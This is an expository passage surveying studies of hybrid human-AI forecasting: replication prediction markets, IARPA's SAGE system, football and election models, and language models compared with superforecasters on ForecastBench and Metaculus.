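*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later test of the MIT idea, a set of markets on whether 30 published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies with new data. The markets ran in April 2023 and covered five findings from each of six fields. The traders were researchers recruited from those fields, 97 of whom took an active part. They had two days to read the papers beforehand, and the outcomes were not yet public.

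The researchers trained the agents, which were not language models, on 402 earlier replications. Each agent bought contracts when a new paper resembled a study it had been built around. The resemblance depended on 41 coded features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence and the standing of the journal. Prices followed the same kind of logarithmic rule that the MIT markets probably used. Each market lasted 12 hours, and each person had $25 to trade with, while each agent had $500.

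All six fields had hybrid and agent-only markets, but only three also had human-only markets. The table gives the mean absolute errors. Always answering 50 percent would give an error of 0.50.

| Field | Human-only | Agent-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.452 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Marketing | – | 0.430 | 0.490 |
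| Political science | – | 0.480 | 0.386 |
| Education | – | 0.458 | 0.488 |

The hybrid markets beat the agent-only markets in four of six fields. In the three fields with all three kinds of market, the average error was about 0.45 for the hybrid markets, 0.44 for people alone and 0.48 for agents alone. This only partly repeats the football pattern, because adding people usually helped the agents but adding agents did not help the people. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the psychology results. In sociology, the hybrid markets clearly beat people alone, but almost entirely because of one finding. That finding replicated, and the human-only market had put the chance of this at 23 percent, compared with 77 percent in the hybrid market.

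The published closing prices also allow a comparison of Brier scores. Over the 15 findings with all three kinds of market, the score was 0.244 for people, 0.258 for the hybrid markets and 0.262 for the agents. Only the people did better, and only slightly, than the 0.250 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

The agents' prices seem to have contained very little information about which studies would replicate. Their prices for all 30 findings lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every study would replicate, and 17 did. On the 15 shared findings, the agents' average price was only one percentage point higher for studies that replicated than for studies that failed. The difference was about 11 points in the human-only markets and 7 in the hybrid ones. In the football experiment, the agents were more accurate than the people on most measures and made errors on different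 plays, so they could improve the combined forecast. In the replication markets, the agents mostly made the traders' collective forecast worse at distinguishing studies that replicated from studies that failed.

The same prices can be used to compare a market with a plain average, which the football papers did not do. Averaging the human-only and agent-only prices for each of the 15 findings gives a Brier score of 0.239, better than that of any of the three markets. One reason is that the hybrid markets' mean price was 0.70, above both the agents' 0.66 and the people's 0.57, whereas an average would fall between them. Well-funded agents may have raised the hybrid price by continuing to buy for 12 hours. Fifteen findings are too few to show that averaging is generally better, but they do not support the idea that a market combines human and machine forecasts better than simple averaging does.

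### A hybrid system for world events

An earlier and much larger test did not use a market. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, held a competition to see whether machine forecasts could improve on a crowd's. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report how their system, SAGE, performed on 398 questions between April and November 2019. The questions covered subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and oil prices.

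The forecasters were paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The 547 who used SAGE were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw charts of past data where these existed, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model as well. A control group of 538 people used a different website with no charts or models. SAGE then combined the human and model forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. In the best version, a model's forecast counted as much as those of four or eight average people, depending on the type of question.

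The best version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent lower than the 0.3398 of the best method that used only the control group. These scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, so they can't be compared with the football scores.

The machines' share of that gain is uncertain. The best version of SAGE used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on twice as many people. The football experiment's hybrid markets had a similar advantage in size. Benjamin and colleagues attributed about 31 percent of SAGE's improvement to a better formula for averaging people's forecasts. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to about 97 percent, and including the models' forecasts in the final average accounted for the remaining 3 percent.

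That breakdown understates the models' influence, because many of SAGE's forecasters had seen a model's forecast before making their own. On questions that SAGE's strongest model could handle, the combined forecasts of groups who had seen model forecasts had a Brier score 6 percent lower than those of groups who had not. Adding the models at the final stage lowered the score by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these improvements was statistically significant on its own. Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, which fits the suggestion in the 2024 meta-analysis that people need some competence at a task to know when to trust a machine.

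The models were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. The researchers deleted forecasters at random to imitate a crowd spread over more questions, and the combined forecast lost much less accuracy when it included the models. An organization with hundreds of questions and few forecasters might value that more than a slightly better score.

### Does the market itself matter?

SAGE's gains came from weighted averaging, which raises the question of what a market adds. Goel and colleagues, in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared the Las Vegas betting market on professional football with much cheaper methods. They were forecasting the results of whole games, which is a different task from forecasting single plays. Their simple model needed only three numbers:

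chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's recent win rate − visitors' recent win rate) / 2

The 0.58 is how often home teams win. If the home team has won 75 percent of its recent games and the visitors 50 percent, the model gives the home team a 70.5 percent chance.

The researchers also converted each method's forecasts into predicted point differences. The typical error was 13.3 points for the market, 13.4 for a plain average of the entries in an online forecasting contest, and 13.7 for the three-number model.

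Those percentages slightly understate the market's usefulness, because much of what happens in a football game is unpredictable by any method. A forecast based only on home advantage had an error of 14.5 points, and the market improved on that by 1.2 points. Without a market, the simple model achieved two thirds of that improvement, and the contest average achieved more than nine tenths.

Combining a market with a model can help even when the two are about equally accurate. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, compared *The Economist*'s statistical model of the 2020 US presidential election with prices on the betting site PredictIt. They used daily forecasts for 13 closely contested states over the 216 days before the election. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1523 for the model, 0.1539 for the market and 0.1499 for a simple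 average of the two.

Averaging helped for a reason similar to the one in the football markets. The model was confident and wrong in a few places, such as Florida, where its final forecast gave the Democrats a 78 percent chance and they lost. The market was too cautious in others, such as Minnesota, where the Democrats won comfortably. Averaging reduced both kinds of error. PredictIt's traders could read *The Economist*'s forecast and bet on it, so the market price was already in part a hybrid, but the average still improved on it.

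The overall gain over the model was only 1.6 percent, based on 13 related results from one election. On the last day before the vote, the gain was about 8 percent. Sethi and colleagues warn that the model would have looked much worse if a state such as Wisconsin had gone the other way. The model gave the winner there a 97 percent chance, and the margin was under 21,000 votes.

They also proposed putting the model into the market as a trader, much as the MIT group had done with its neural networks. In a simulation using the actual prices, a program that traded on the model's forecasts and started with $1,000 in each state made a 16 percent profit. That suggests the model contained information that the prices didn't fully reflect. But the program would have lost money if the results in Arizona and Wisconsin had both been reversed.

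Nagar's answer to the finding that markets are barely more accurate was that they reward people for paying attention, make forecasting more enjoyable, and may make a forecast easier to accept for those who took part in it. These arguments are reasonable, but incentives don't always work. In several of the replication markets, a fair number of participants never traded, even though they had to make at least three trades to collect their earnings.

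Goel and colleagues raised speed as another possible advantage of markets. In the 1996 election cycle, the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference, because traders guessed he was about to withdraw. A poll or model would have taken longer to react. Goel and colleagues suspected that few decisions need a forecast that quickly. The case for markets is probably strongest where news arrives constantly and somebody has to act on it.

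### Language models catch up with expert forecasters

The programs in all of these studies were narrow statistical models limited to coded data. Language models can also read the news.

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions, drawn from regularly published statistics, and market questions, drawn from prediction platforms. Around October 2025, the best model in the comparison, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

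The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first AI to do so. In April, superforecasters still led on those questions by about 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

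Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on statistical adjustment. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. These are fair criticisms of the benchmark, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

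Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
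|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), though four of the ten finished above every bot. The spring round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another competition on the site, the Summer Metaculus Cup, in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

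By late 2026, then, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were roughly level on questions of this kind.

Market prices have been harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the prices in heavily traded markets. On an easier set of market questions, where the system could see the current price, its Brier score was 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price itself (lower is better). The best language model in an earlier study could also see the price on those questions, but it scored 0.109, which was worse than the price alone.

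### Do people still improve the forecast?

*AIA Forecaster* also comes closest to testing whether people can improve a strong AI forecaster. In the heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the AI system, and the average of the two was more accurate than the price alone. So in November 2025, adding a forecast made largely by human traders still lowered the error of one of the best AI systems.

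Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied the opposite addition, of language models to forecasts that already exist. They worked out when a less accurate forecaster is worth including. Suppose that g is the existing forecast, f is the model's forecast and y is the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The combined forecast moves some fraction w of the way from g to f:

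combined forecast = g + w(f − g)

The value of w that gives the lowest Brier score is

w = −average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

The term g − y is the existing forecast's error, and f − g is the model's disagreement with it. If the model tends to be lower when the existing forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low, the first average is negative and w is positive, so the model should get some weight even if it is much less accurate overall. If its disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, w is zero and adding the model does not improve the forecast.

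The researchers tried this on 4,974 questions, mostly from prediction markets and forecasting crowds. The best of their four language models had a Brier score of 0.0946, against 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after adjustment for calibration. Combining the model forecasts with the existing ones lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35 percent. The models were fairly weak open ones that could not search the web, and the events they forecast had already happened. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but its uncertainty range included zero.

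The gain from adding model forecasts depended on how much information the existing forecast already contained. On INFER, a crowd forecasting site, the Brier score fell from 0.0716 to 0.0668. On Polymarket, a large betting market, the score barely changed, from 0.0601 to 0.0597. The models' average weight in the combined forecast was 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. Prices in busy markets probably already reflected most of the information in the models' forecasts.

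They also found that the benefit of combining the two forecasts fell by about half when the language models saw the existing forecast before making their own. In a market, every trader sees the price before trading. If people and programs react to a price as these models reacted to the forecast, a market loses some of the independent information that a separate poll would keep. This might partly explain why a plain average did better than the hybrid markets on the replication findings.

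Nobody appears to have published a direct test of adding human forecasts to the best AI systems of late 2026. Adding them should still help while people and AI are equally accurate, for a mathematical reason. Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score lower than the mean of their separate scores by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, as in play 29 of the football game. If people and an AI have equal Brier scores on the same questions, their average must beat both, unless they always agree. With a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 10 percentage points, the improvement is 0.0025, or about 3 percent of a Brier score of 0.08.

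Averaging human and AI forecasts would stop helping if AI moved well ahead. A plain average beats the better forecaster only if the difference between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared gap between their forecasts. With a typical gap of 10 percentage points, people's Brier score could be at most 0.005 worse than the AI's before including them did harm. With a gap of 20 points, it could be 0.02 worse. If people were given less weight, their forecasts could still help at larger score differences, provided that their disagreements with the AI still helped reveal its mistakes. Metaculus's results show that adding weaker forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the ten best bots.

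How much people and AI disagree depends partly on whether the AI is copying human forecasts. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its reasoning, relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90. Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose this one favorable example, but it illustrates how people could add useful information, by disagreeing with both the market and the AI and being right.

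People may keep an advantage for longer on unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. An example is estimating how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Malone's proposal to use prediction markets to choose between corporate strategies would need such forecasts, because a company would have to compare what would happen under each strategy.
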